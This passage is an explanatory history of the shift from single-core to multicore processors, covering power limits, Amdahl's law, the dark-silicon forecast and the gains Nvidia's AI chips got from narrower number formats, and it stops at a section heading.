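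A processor that starts many instructions at once needs a great deal of control logic. Whenever a result is ready, the processor has to find the queued instructions that need it. The number of one-bit comparators this takes is the number of bits in a register's label, times the entries in the queue, times the inputs per instruction, times the instructions started per cycle. The large processor, with 160 registers and 128 queue entries, needs 8 × 128 × 3 × 6 = 18,432 comparators. The four small ones, with 40 registers and eight queue entries each, need 4 × (6 × 8 × 3 × 2) = 1,152 in total. In the large processor's floor plan, the logic for out-of-order execution took up about 30 per cent of the chip and the arithmetic units only 18 per cent.

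In simulations, the large processor was 30 per cent faster than one small processor on programs that could not be divided. On programs whose parts had to exchange results often, it was at most 10 per cent faster than the four small processors together. When the work came in large independent pieces, or when several programs ran at once, the four small processors were 50 to 100 per cent faster.

This case rested on chip area, slow wires and the limited parallelism within ordinary programs, not heat. Hammond, Nayfeh and Olukotun later compared three designs for chips with a billion transistors and judged the multiprocessor the easiest to build. Other architects replied that programs running on several processors could tolerate slow communication between chips, so each chip should hold one processor, as powerful as possible. According to the National Research Council, multiprocessor chips attracted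 little attention in the 1990s because single-processor performance was still growing by more than 50 per cent a year and power was not yet a limit.

### Pollack's rule and the saving from slower cores

Intel's engineers called the diminishing return from larger cores Pollack's rule, after their colleague Fred Pollack. In the version the ITRS used in 2001, a new core design takes two to three times the area of its predecessor in the same process but delivers only 1.4 to 1.6 times the performance. Performance therefore grows roughly as the square root of area. A core four times as large is about twice as fast, while four small cores in the same area can do four times the work of one if the work divides perfectly. The large core is still faster for any task that can run on only one core.

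Intel's 90 nm Pentium 4 gained less performance from its extra transistors than the rule predicts. Clark (2004), in *New Pentium Line From Intel Puts Features on Hold*, reported that it had 125 million transistors, compared with 55 million in the previous version, but performed about the same at the same clock frequency. About 25 million of the extra transistors went into a larger cache, and much of the rest supported a longer pipeline meant for higher clock frequencies that the chip never reached.

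Large cores also used more energy for each instruction. The National Research Council reports that, with manufacturing improvements factored out, the Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as Intel's 486 and used 23 times the power. Six 486-like cores built with the Pentium 4's manufacturing process could therefore have matched its speed on perfectly divisible work with about a quarter of the power, ignoring the circuits needed to connect them.

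Running the cores more slowly saves power in a different way. In the formula P = αCV²f, a second core doubles C. If both cores run at half the frequency and half the voltage, switching power becomes

2 × (1/2)² × 1/2 = 1/4

of the original, and the two cores together still complete as many cycles per second as the single one did. The ITRS gave this example in its 2001 edition. All of the saving comes from the voltage. With two cores at half the frequency and the full voltage, the result is 2 × 1/2 = 1, and the second core saves nothing.

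In theory, a circuit could run at half its original frequency on half the voltage. With a threshold of 0.3 V, cutting the supply from 1.0 V to 0.5 V raises the switching time from 1.43 to 2.5 units, a factor of only 1.75. Commercial processors did not go that low, partly because of unstable memory cells and variation between transistors. The AMD processor in Naffziger's 2006 talk needed 1.40 V at 2.6 GHz and 1.10 V at 1 GHz. Interpolating gives about 1.16 V at 1.3 GHz, so two such cores at half speed would use (1.16/1.40)², or 69 per cent, of the switching power of one core at full speed. Before counting leakage from the second core, that is a saving of 31 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if the voltage were halved.

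The trade also works only once, because repeating it with four cores would require 0.25 V, which is below the threshold voltage in this example. Once voltage stops falling, chipmakers can still double the number of cores with each 1.4-fold shrink, but they gain much less each time. The table's figures leave out leakage and are for work that divides perfectly among the cores.

| Cores doubled in one process generation | Supply voltage | Clock frequency | Switching power | Total cycles per second |
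|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal scaling | ÷ 1.4 | × 1.4 | unchanged | × 2.8 |
| Voltage and clock fixed | unchanged | unchanged | × 1.4 | × 2 |
| Voltage fixed, clock lowered to hold power | unchanged | ÷ 1.4 | unchanged | × 1.4 |

A chip already at its power limit improves by only a factor of 1.4 per generation, half the factor that ideal scaling would have given. The National Research Council also expected multicore chips to reach their own power limits within a few years.

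### POWER4 and the roadmap's new processor model

IBM began work on its POWER4 server processor in 1996. According to IBM's own history, the company then ranked last of five in the Unix server market. IBM's 1999 conference presentation, *Power4*, described a chip with two processors running above 1 GHz. The chip went on sale in October 2001, running at up to 1.3 GHz.

POWER4's designers still aimed for high clock frequency. *POWER4 System Microarchitecture* (Tendler, Dodson and colleagues, 2001) lists "very high frequency design" among their guiding principles, along with high throughput for many simultaneous tasks. The second core used extra transistors on a machine that already had many separate tasks to run. The two cores shared a level-2 cache and looked to software like an ordinary two-processor server, so operating systems written for such servers could use both at once.

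The ITRS adopted the same idea in 2001. From the 130 nm generation on, its model processor had several cores, and their number doubled with each generation. Chip area stayed at 140 mm² for desktop chips and 310 mm² for servers, because power limits would have prevented designers from using more logic efficiently. Each core stayed at 20 to 25 million transistors. The ITRS also gave reasons other than power for using several cores. Designers could reuse one tested core many times, smaller cores had shorter wires, and a manufacturer could sell a chip with one faulty core as a cheaper model. The ITRS also expected specialised "helper engines" for jobs such as graphics and encryption.

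The schedule put two cores at 130 nm. IBM had moved to two cores one generation earlier, at 180 nm, and Intel's desktop chips did so one generation later, at 90 nm. The forecast for later generations was much too high. Doubling the number of cores every generation would give 64 at 22 nm, but Intel's mainstream desktop chips of that generation had four. The model also combined more cores with rising clock frequencies, although the saving in its two-core example depended on a lower clock.

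The 2007 edition divided the new transistors more evenly. The number of cores and the number of transistors per core would each grow by a factor of about 1.4 per generation. The additional transistors could make each core faster, which buyers still needed for programs that ran on only one core.

### Intel's cancellations in 2004

Before Intel needed an alternative to the Pentium 4, it had one in the Pentium M, a laptop processor launched in 2003 that ran at lower clock frequencies and used much less power. That November, the Wall Street Journal ran a front-page article on Intel's laptop business, *Change of Pace* (Clark, 2003), with a headline about speed not being everything in chips. Intel still planned to use clock frequency as the selling point for desktop computers. The next Pentium 4, code-named Tejas, was due in 2005, together with a related server chip, Jayhawk.

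In May 2004 Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk. Its spokesman Bill Kircos told eWeek that all its processor lines would include dual-core chips by the end of 2005, and that it made no sense to launch Tejas and Jayhawk just before dual-core chips replaced them. According to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*, the change brought dual-core designs forward by 12 to 18 months. A month earlier, Sun Microsystems had dropped its UltraSparc 5 in favour of a multicore chip.

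Accounts differ on why Intel cancelled the chips. Kircos told IT World Canada that the cancellations had nothing to do with engineering or manufacturing difficulties. But the same article mentions reports that both chips used even more power than the 90 nm Pentium 4, and R&D World linked the decision to power problems in the 90 nm process. John Markoff reported in a New York Times article, quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004), that Intel had publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall" and was disbanding one of its most advanced design groups. Paul Otellini, then Intel's president, told financial analysts that the change was "a very hard toggle of our product line".

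The analyst Nathan Brookwood asked in R&D World whether Intel was moving faster because multicore looked better or because the other path looked worse. The second explanation fits the evidence better. The existing Pentium 4 was close to the limit of air cooling, and Intel would have had less reason to abandon two chips a year before their launch if it had merely found a better design.

Intel had planned to release a 4 GHz Pentium 4 at the end of 2004. In July it postponed the chip to the first quarter of 2005 to "better meet our customers' volume requirements", according to Semiconductor Digest (2004). CRN's *Intel Shifts Focus From 4GHz P4 To Dual-Core Processors* attributes the delay to inventory, market and internal execution problems. On 14 October Intel cancelled the chip, kept 3.8 GHz as its highest clock frequency and promised a version with twice the cache. Gruener, in *Intel cancels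 top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, reported that Intel's shares fell 2.3 per cent and that a 25-year run, in which clock speeds had risen more than 750-fold, had ended "for now".

Even then, few people treated the stop as permanent. Hachman (2004), in *Intel Cancels 4-GHz Pentium 4*, could not get Intel to say whether the current design had reached a ceiling, and wrote that faster speeds had come to seem inevitable. The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004) correctly identified the cause, that single-core chips were becoming too hot, yet predicted that Intel would pass 4 GHz in 2006. Intel's desktop flagship was still at 3.9 GHz in 2013.

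### The first dual-core PCs and Core 2

On 18 April 2005, Intel (2005) announced that Dell and two smaller manufacturers had begun selling PCs with its first dual-core processor. AMD followed three days later with dual-core versions of its Opteron server chip. AMD's dual-core desktop chip, the Athlon 64 X2, went on sale on 31 May. The table compares these chips with Intel's fastest single-core processor and with the design that replaced it.

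| Processor | On sale | Cores | Clock frequency | Rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Pentium 4 | 2004 | 1 | 3.8 GHz | 115 W |
| Intel Pentium Extreme Edition 840 | April 2005 | 2 | 3.2 GHz | 130 W |
| AMD dual-core Opteron | April 2005 | 2 | 1.8–2.2 GHz | 95 W |
| Intel Core 2 Extreme X6800 | July 2006 | 2 | 2.93 GHz | 75 W |

All of these chips differed somewhat from the two-core example. TechPowerUp's *Intel Pentium Extreme Edition 840* lists 230 million transistors, almost twice as many as in a single 90 nm Pentium 4. The chip's clock was only 16 per cent slower than the fastest Pentium 4's, so its two cores together completed 68 per cent more cycles per second. Intel used the second core to raise total performance at the limit of air cooling, whereas the example keeps performance constant and saves power.

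In May 2005, Intel charged $851 for the single-core Pentium 4 670, which ran at 3.8 GHz, and $530 for the Pentium D 840, which had two cores at 3.2 GHz. The cheapest dual-core model cost $241. The difference suggests that some buyers still valued frequency highly, though Intel may also have priced the dual-core chips low to speed up the move to multiple cores.

AMD's design made the change easier for server manufacturers. The dual-core Opteron fitted the same socket as the single-core version and needed only an update to the computer's startup software, according to Datamation's *AMD Launching Dual Core Opteron, Athlon*. AMD had planned the launch for mid-2005 but brought it forward because testing went well. It advertised performance gains of up to 90 per cent on application servers (*AMD launches Dual-Core processors for servers and workstations*, 2005) and up to 80 per cent for the Athlon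 64 X2 (AMD, 2005). Both figures were best cases, on software that could use two cores.

Intel was first to sell a dual-core PC processor, but it was slower in servers, where customers had more use for the second core. Its dual-core Xeon for servers with four or more processors started shipping on 1 November 2005, six months after AMD's equivalent, even though Intel had moved the launch forward from early 2006 (Intel, 2005). IT World Canada's sources expected the first dual-core Xeon for two-processor servers to keep the Pentium 4's power-hungry design, because Intel had invested so much in it and server makers did not want to test a new design and a second core at the same time.

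The real replacement came from Intel's laptop line. Those sources had said in May 2004 that Intel would move to the Pentium M's design, and that two cores of that design would fit on a chip much more easily. Core 2, a descendant of that design, arrived in July 2006, 26 months after Intel cancelled Tejas. It was faster than the Pentium 4 chips it replaced, though it ran at a lower clock frequency and used less power. Intel had spent years teaching customers to compare processors by gigahertz, but in 2004 it had announced that it would replace clock speeds with model numbers in its marketing.

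POWER4 took nearly five years from start to sale. A company that waits for its clock speeds to stall does not have that long, so it has to sell whatever else its engineers have already designed. IBM and AMD had dual-core designs under way, and Intel had the Pentium M. Without the Pentium M, Intel would probably have needed much longer than 26 months. Because it changed late, Intel still had to cancel two chips and disband a design group, and for about a year its dual-core desktop processors consisted of two hot cores from a design it had already decided to abandon.

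### Preparing software for several cores

Servers could use a second core immediately because they handle many independent requests. Most PC programs, however, were a single sequence of instructions, so they ran on only one core. In *Scaling to the End of Silicon*, a talk to supercomputer specialists, Burger (2005) described adding more cores as "passing the buck" to the programmer.

Burger also estimated how much programmers would have to contribute. If transistors kept getting faster by 17 per cent a year, they would improve performance by a factor of 10 from 2005 to 2020. Matching the 500-fold growth of earlier decades required a further factor of 50, the same as the expected growth in the number of transistors. Deeper pipelines had supplied a factor of about 10 of that 50, and Burger concluded that this part would now have to come from doing more things at once. Clock frequencies rose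 by much less than a factor of 10 after 2005, so parallel software would have had to contribute more than Burger estimated to match the earlier growth.

The C++ expert Herb Sutter explained the problem to ordinary programmers in *The Free Lunch Is Over*, a March 2005 article in Dr. Dobb's Journal. For decades, programmers with a slow program could wait for the next processor to make it fast enough. Sutter pointed out that if the trend before 2003 had continued, Intel would have been selling 10 GHz chips by early 2005. He argued that most programs would now get substantially faster only if programmers divided them into parts that could run at the same time. He also warned that two 3 GHz cores are not equivalent to one 6 GHz processor, because many tasks cannot keep both cores busy and coordinating them takes time.

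Chipmakers began preparing developers only shortly before multicore chips arrived. In February 2005, two months before its first dual-core PCs, Intel (2005) said it was investing heavily to get the industry ready. In August, Intel (2005) announced a programme to provide thousands of dual-core test systems to software developers and large customers. Existing programs were the hardest to adapt, because dividing a large application written for one core often means redesigning it. It was easier to add new features that ran on a second core, or to use a database or library that specialists had already made parallel.

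In December 2006, Krste Asanović, David Patterson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research*. They thought the industry's plan to double the number of conventional cores every generation would bring diminishing returns, perhaps at 16 or 32 cores. They proposed designing for thousands of small, efficient cores per chip. To find out what such chips would need to do well, they sorted programs into 13 recurring patterns of calculation and communication, such as dense matrix operations or graph searches. Designers could then test a new chip or programming language against these patterns instead of against old programs written for a single core.

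Intel and Microsoft began paying for this kind of research in March 2008, when they promised $20 million over five years for parallel-computing centres at Berkeley and the University of Illinois. By then, dual-core PCs had been on sale for almost three years, and IBM's first dual-core server was more than six years old.

Some programs could run in parallel sooner by using graphics processors (GPUs), which already had many simple arithmetic units because drawing an image means repeating similar calculations for a very large number of points. Researchers had used GPUs for other work since the early 2000s, but at first they had to write each calculation as a drawing task. Brook, a 2004 programming language from Stanford, did much of this conversion for them. In November 2006, Nvidia introduced CUDA, which let programmers write for its GPUs in an extended version of C. Physical simulations and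 image processing suited GPUs well because they largely apply the same operation to many pieces of data. Most office software does not work this way and gained little from GPUs.

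## Estimating what parallelism could return

Extra cores speed up only the work that programmers can divide, and every core needs power. Engineers knew both limits by 2005. Once chipmakers had committed to multicore, a forecaster could have used these limits in a simple calculation and come much closer to later growth than by assuming that performance would keep growing as fast as it had with rising clock speeds.

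### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that engineers should concentrate on making single processors faster, because the parts of a job that have to run in sequence would hold back a machine with many processors. Amdahl's law puts this argument into a formula:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the original running time that programmers can divide among cores, and n is the number of cores.

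Suppose a job takes 100 seconds on one core and 90 per cent of the work can be split evenly among cores. On 16 cores, the sequential part still takes 10 seconds and the rest takes 90/16 = 5.6 seconds. The job finishes in 15.6 seconds, 6.4 times as fast as on one core. Even with unlimited cores it would take 10 seconds, so the speedup cannot exceed a factor of 10.

| Share that divides | 2 cores | 4 cores | 16 cores | 64 cores | Unlimited cores |
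|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.6× | 1.9× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 75% | 1.6× | 2.3× | 3.4× | 3.8× | 4× |
| 90% | 1.8× | 3.1× | 6.4× | 8.8× | 10× |
| 99% | 2.0× | 3.9× | 13.9× | 39× | 100× |

For a given program, then, adding cores provides a one-time gain. If 90 per cent of the program's work can run in parallel, going from one core to two multiplies its speed by 1.8, going from eight to 16 by 1.4, and going from 32 to 64 by only 1.1.

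The gains AMD advertised for its first dual-core chips allow a rough estimate of the limit on speedup from adding cores. In AMD's best cases, the second core made programs 90 per cent faster on servers and 80 per cent faster on desktops. If sequential work explains why these gains fell short of 100 per cent, about 95 and 89 per cent of the work in those programs ran in parallel. With unlimited cores, they would run 19 and 9 times as fast as on one core.

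Amdahl's law assumes that people run the same job on the larger machine. Sun and Chen (2010), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's law in the multicore era*, argued that this makes the outlook too pessimistic, because users with more cores often take on bigger problems, such as a weather model with a finer grid. If the parallel part of the 100-second job grows 16-fold and the sequential part stays at 10 seconds, 16 cores do 14.5 times as much work in the same time. The argument is a good one when applied to scientific computing and servers, but it doesn't help someone who wants an existing program to respond faster.

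### Core size against core count

A designer with more transistors can also use them to build larger cores, which speed up the sequential part. In 2008 Mark Hill and Michael Marty extended Amdahl's law to cover this choice, and they later reviewed their predictions (Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*). They divided a chip's resources into equal units, each enough for one small core, and applied Pollack's rule, so a core made from r units runs √r times as fast as a small one. For a chip with n units and cores of equal size, the speedup over one small core is

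1 / ((1 − p)/√r + p√r/n)

The table applies their model to a program that is 90 per cent parallel, on a chip with 16 units and on one with 256.

| Layout | 16 units | 256 units |
|---|---|---|
| One core using the whole chip | 4.0× | 16× |
| Small cores only | 6.4× | 9.7× |
| Eight equal cores | 6.7× | 27× |
| One large core and many small ones, best mix | 8.9× | 66× |
| Ideal chip that merges its cores for sequential work | 12× | 102× |

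On the larger chip, 256 small cores are slower than one huge core, because the sequential part runs so slowly on a small core. In the formula, running time is shortest with p/(1 − p) equal cores, which is nine for this program and 99 for one that is 99 per cent parallel. Once a chip is big enough for that many cores, the best use of further transistors in this model is to make each core larger.

The ideal chip in the last row does not exist, but the boost clock is similar in that it gives one core extra power while the others are idle. Hill and Marty said they had anticipated both this and chips that mix large and small cores in their model. They also said they had underestimated how much the end of Dennard scaling would matter and how many specialised units chipmakers would add.

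Power limits greatly reduce the forecast speedup. With voltage fixed, a chip at its power limit can double its cores in each process generation only if it lowers the clock by a factor of 1.4. After four generations it has 16 cores running at a quarter of the original frequency. The 90 per cent parallel program then runs only 6.4/4 = 1.6 times as fast as on the original single core. If the chip can return to full frequency whenever only one core is busy, the running time falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/16 = 0.325 of the original, which is 3.1 times as fast. At two years per generation, this 3.1-fold speedup is a gain of about 15 per cent a year. The estimate ignores better core designs, which would raise it, and leakage, which would lower it.

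### The dark-silicon forecast

*Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) made the same kind of forecast in much more detail. Hadi Esmaeilzadeh defined dark silicon as the part of a chip that must stay powered off at all times because of power limits, in an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group (MIRI's *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013)). Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues examined whether processor performance could double with each of the five process generations from 45 nm to 8 nm, a 32-fold gain in total.

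They combined three models:

- A device model gave the speed, voltage and power of transistors in each generation. One version used the ITRS projections of 2010, and a more cautious one used estimates by Shekhar Borkar.
- A core model gave the least power and area a core needs for a given speed. They drew these curves along the edge of the data for 20 Intel and AMD processors made at 45 nm.
- A chip model filled a fixed area of 111 mm² and a fixed power budget of 125 W, the amounts that four cores of a 2008 Intel desktop chip used. It added cores until it ran out of area or power, or until doubling the number of cores gained less than 10 per cent.

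They ran the chip model for 12 programs from PARSEC, a suite of parallel benchmarks. The share of a program that could be divided among cores ranged from 75 to 99.99 per cent. For each program they searched hundreds of designs, from a few large cores to many small ones, and kept the fastest.

In one of their examples, power overtakes area as the limit on the number of cores. A core from an Intel laptop chip took 22.3 mm² and 15.6 W at 45 nm. The area budget allowed about five such cores and the power budget eight, so area was the limit. Under the ITRS projections, the same core at 8 nm takes 0.71 mm² and 1.88 W. The area budget then allows 156 cores but the power budget only about 67, so some 57 per cent of the area stays dark. The table gives the results for the whole study, including the version published as *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues,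 2013).

| From 45 nm to 8 nm | ITRS projections | Cautious projections |
|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency of the same core | 3.85× | 1.34× |
| Power of the same core | 0.12× | 0.22× |
| Average speedup, best design for each program | 7.9× | 3.7× |
| Average speedup, CPU-like chips | 7.9× | 3.5× |
| Average speedup, GPU-like chips | 2.7× | 2.4× |
| Target | 32× | 32× |
| Cores that give 90% of the best speedup | 35 | 20 |

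Under the ITRS projections, 21 per cent of the chip would already be dark at 22 nm, and more than half at 8 nm. The paper's "nearly 24-fold gap" is the difference between 32 and 7.9. As a ratio, the shortfall is about fourfold, or nearly ninefold under the cautious projections. The annual rate depends on the period used. The 2011 paper spreads the 7.9-fold gain over the roadmap's schedule to 2024 and gets 16 per cent a year, while the 2013 version spreads it over ten years and gets 23 per cent. Both give a cautious figure of 14 per cent a year, close to the 15 per cent from the simple calculation above.

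Both power and the programs themselves limited the speedup. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues assumed practically unlimited power, eight of the 12 programs still sped up no more than tenfold, because too little of their work could run in parallel. When they instead raised the parallel share to 99 per cent and kept the power limit, most programs sped up only about 15-fold. The design with the best average speed had 442 cores, but 35 cores delivered 90 per cent of its speedup, so a chipmaker would have little reason to pay for the other 407.

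### Criticisms and later chips

The main technical criticism came within months, from Purdue University. *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011) argued that a chip short of power should run more of its cores at a lower clock speed instead of switching some off. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had ruled out lowering the clock speed alone, because lowering the voltage with it saves more power. The Purdue group replied that once the voltage can go no lower, reducing the clock speed is the only step left, and that doing so reduces performance less than it seems to.

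Suppose a core spends 80 per cent of its time waiting for memory and 20 per cent computing. Halving its clock frequency doubles the computing time, so the work takes 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 times as long. Ignoring leakage, the core now uses half the power, so the chip can run two of these cores in place of one. Together they do 2/1.2 = 1.67 times as much work. If the original core never waited for memory, the two slower cores would do only as much work as it did.

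In the group's results for 11 nm, running every core slowly beat a dark-silicon design, which leaves some cores idle, by 81 per cent on memory-intensive programs and made little difference on compute-intensive ones. For business servers, where response time also matters, slowing the cores less gave 29 per cent more throughput than the dark-silicon design, with response times within 10 per cent of it. The group did not claim to recover the old trend, and its model assumes that memory bandwidth grows with the number of cores. Taylor (2012), in *Is dark silicon useful?*, uses "dark or dim silicon" for circuits that are idle or running well below full speed.

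Later desktop chips slowed their cores ("dim" silicon) more than they left parts of the chip unpowered ("dark" silicon). Their base clocks are well below the boost clocks that one or two cores can reach. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had thought that manufacturers would make smaller chips rather than sell dark ones.

Their cautious projections were also more accurate for clock frequency. The laptop core in their example ran at 3.06 GHz. The ITRS projections had it reaching 11.8 GHz by 8 nm, and the cautious ones 4.1 GHz. Desktop flagships of 2024 had base clocks of 3.2 to 4.3 GHz and boost clocks of around 6 GHz.

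Servers exceeded the forecast partly by using more power than the fixed budget it assumed. That budget came from a 2008 desktop chip with four 3.2 GHz cores and a 130 W rating. At its base clock, AMD's 96-core EPYC 9686F of 2026 completes about 25 times as many cycles per second with nearly four times the power, so cycles per watt rose about 6.6-fold in 18 years. Each cycle also does more work than in 2008, but the improvement is still far slower than doubling with each generation.

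The 2011 paper also warned that the multicore era might end in 2014, after only nine years. That was wrong for servers, whose core counts were still rising in 2026, though the study had not modelled server programs directly. The prediction was closer for desktops. According to Hill and Marty, Apple's MacBook Pro laptop had two cores in 2006 and four in 2017.

Researchers had been preparing for chips with 100 or even 1,000 cores. If desktop core counts had doubled every two years from two in 2005, they would have reached about 1,400 by 2024. Of that year's chips, AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X has 16 cores and Intel's Core Ultra 9 285K has 24, including 16 small ones. Desktop core counts therefore doubled about every five or six years. This leaves them close to the 20 cores at which the cautious projections reach 90 per cent of the best speedup. The match may be partly luck, since the study optimised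 for parallel benchmarks rather than for what people run on a PC.

### Measured growth after 2003

The best-known record of processor performance is a chart in the seventh edition of the textbook *Computer Architecture* (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2025). The chart plots the fastest scores on the SPEC integer benchmarks, relative to a 1978 minicomputer. The growth rates below come from the book's opening chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), whose data run to about 2022.

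| Period | Growth per year | Total over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | about 1,200× |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 5.2× |
| 2011–2015 | just under 12% | 1.6× |
| 2015–2022 | 9% | 1.8× |

Single-program performance grew about 15-fold between 2003 and 2022. At 52 per cent a year, it would have grown about 2,900-fold. A forecast in 2004 of either growth at that rate or no growth would therefore have been wrong. Intel's highest desktop clock rose from 3.2 to 5.8 GHz over the same period, a factor of 1.8. The remaining factor of about eight came from sources including better core designs, larger caches and improved compilers.

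The chart overstates the growth of a single core by an unknown amount, because since 2007 the fastest scores have come from compilers that automatically spread parts of a program over several cores. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (Preshing, 2012) cites two other estimates from the period. Bill Dally of Nvidia had predicted that single-threaded performance would grow 19 per cent a year, and put the actual figure nearer 5 per cent. An AMD engineer's graph showed it falling. Preshing thought both estimates looked a little low.

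Hennessy and Patterson also revised their textbook's figure for annual performance growth in the latest period, from 3.5 per cent (doubling every 20 years) in the sixth edition to 9 per cent (doubling every eight years) in the seventh. The sixth edition had only a few years of data after 2015, too few to show whether the slowdown was temporary or lasting.

The seventh edition attributes the slowdown to power, Amdahl's law and slower growth in transistor counts. Extending Moore's law from the Intel chip in the 2010 edition would give about 106 billion transistors by 2022, five times the 20 billion in Apple's M2, a laptop chip released that year. The dark-silicon study assumed that transistor density would keep doubling with each generation, so its forecast was too optimistic on this point.

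### Why the outcome differed by workload

Ordinary desktop programs, most of them written as a single sequence of instructions, gained least from extra cores. A second core can run background tasks, and a few more can help with jobs such as video encoding, but the next dozen are often idle. Most of the PARSEC programs could not make good use of 100 cores, even though they were chosen for being parallel.

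A server gets more independent requests as it gains users, as in Sun and Chen's argument. Hill and Marty note that Intel's largest Xeon server chips went from two cores to 28 in about a decade, several times the growth in laptops. But the requests still compete for memory, storage and network connections, and Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues pointed out that this competition makes some of the work sequential. They expected dark silicon wherever the effective parallel share was below 99 per cent.

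Graphics work comes closest to dividing perfectly among cores. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues applied their method to ray tracing, which follows the paths of light through a scene, the best design at 8 nm had 4,864 cores and only 8 per cent dark silicon. Nvidia's Fermi graphics chips already had 512 cores when the study came out in 2011, though each core was far simpler than a CPU core. The forecasts of hundreds of cores had therefore come true by then, but on graphics chips rather than CPUs.

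Neural networks resemble graphics in this respect, because most of their arithmetic consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can compute the entries of the result separately. The dark-silicon study did not include neural networks. Its average gain of 2.7-fold for GPU-like chips is a poor guide to their gains, because it comes from general-purpose programs poorly suited to GPUs. A forecaster who applied that average to all computing would have underestimated the gains for neural networks, the workload that later benefited most.

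### Slower progress or progress on other chips

People who say that progress slowed usually measure how long a general-purpose processor takes to finish one program. The evidence for a slowdown on this measure is strong. Annual growth in performance fell from 52 per cent to single digits, and Hill and Marty estimated in 2017 that cores were about 20 times slower than they would have been if their speed had kept doubling every 18 months after 2003. The textbook's growth rates imply a shortfall of more than 60-fold.

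People who say that progress moved elsewhere measure total calculations per second, per watt or per dollar, on whichever chip suits the work. In 2011, the National Research Council recommended specialised computing units as a promising approach. Hennessy (2020) wrote in slides that Amdahl's law had ended the "easy" multicore era, and that demand had shifted from desktops to mobile devices and cloud computing. By 2025, Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis considered specialisation the only remaining way to improve energy use, performance and cost significantly.

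The two readings are compatible, but gains on the second measure do not make up for losses on the first. A specialised chip speeds up only the programs that fit it, and only after someone has rewritten them. Amdahl's law also applies. If a chip runs 90 per cent of a job 100 times as fast and leaves the rest on an ordinary core, the job as a whole runs 9.2 times as fast, and the remaining time depends almost entirely on the speed of that core.

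## Applying the method to number formats in AI chips

Neural networks gained more than most software from parallel chips, and they also tolerate imprecise arithmetic. Nvidia, whose GPUs are among the most widely used AI accelerators, has therefore made its chips faster by using fewer bits for each number. A floating-point format divides its bits among a sign, an exponent that sets the number's size, and a fraction that sets its precision. The 4-bit format in Nvidia's current chips has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

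### Dally's breakdowns of the gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has twice broken down by cause the rise in the company's single-chip inference speed, meaning how fast one chip runs a trained network. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) covers a 1,000-fold gain over ten years, which the trade press named Huang's law after Nvidia's chief executive, according to *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt). *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) covers a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years. The last two columns below are calculated from the 2024 breakdown, with each cause's share measured on a logarithmic scale.

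| Factor | Ten years | 12 years | Share of the 12-year rise | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× | 41% | 1.33× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | 30% | 1.23× |
| Manufacturing | 2.5× | 3× | 13% | 1.10× |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2× | 2× | 8% | 1.06× |
| Die size | – | 2× | 8% | 1.06× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× | 100% | 2.03× |

The total grew about 2.0-fold a year, or about 1.5-fold without the format factor. Manufacturing alone contributed 1.1-fold. Between the two versions, the factors for formats, die size and manufacturing all rose, but complex instructions and sparsity added nothing.

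Dally compares two chip speeds that are measured differently. The K20X of 2012 performed 3.94 trillion FP32 operations a second, while the B200 of 2024 is rated at 20,000 trillion FP4 operations a second. The B200 figure includes multiplications the chip skips because one input is zero. On dense arithmetic, which skips nothing, Blackwell (the B200's generation) reaches 10,000 trillion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so the gain is about 2,500-fold. Programs that still need FP32 have gained far less. Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, performs 130 trillion FP32 operations a second, 33 times the K20X's rate after 14 years.

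Dally's chart also gives a speed for each chip along the way. The table adds Rubin's peak rate for FP4 inference.

| Chip | Year | Bits per number | Trillion operations per second | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 32 | 3.94 | – |
| P100 | 2016 | 16 | 21.2 | 5.4× |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 125 | 5.9× |
| Q8000 | 2018 | 8 | 261 | 2.1× |
| A100 | 2020 | 8, sparse | 1,248 | 4.8× |
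| H100 | 2022 | 8, sparse | 4,000 | 3.2× |
| B200 | 2024 | 4, sparse | 20,000 | 5.0× |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4, sparse | 50,000 | 2.5× |

Four of these steps left the number of bits unchanged. They brought gains of 5.9, 4.8, 3.2 and 2.5, so progress without a narrower format has slowed. The first of the four also took only one year, while the others took about two years each.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covers 47 accelerators, provides an independent check. FP32 performance doubled every 2.3 years (1.35-fold growth a year) without help from narrower formats or matrix instructions. FP32 performance per watt doubled every three years (1.26-fold growth a year). The per-watt rate is well above the 1.10-fold a year that Dally attributes to manufacturing, also per watt, so his split probably leaves out some gains from better circuits and chip layouts.

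### Why an eightfold cut in bits returned 32×

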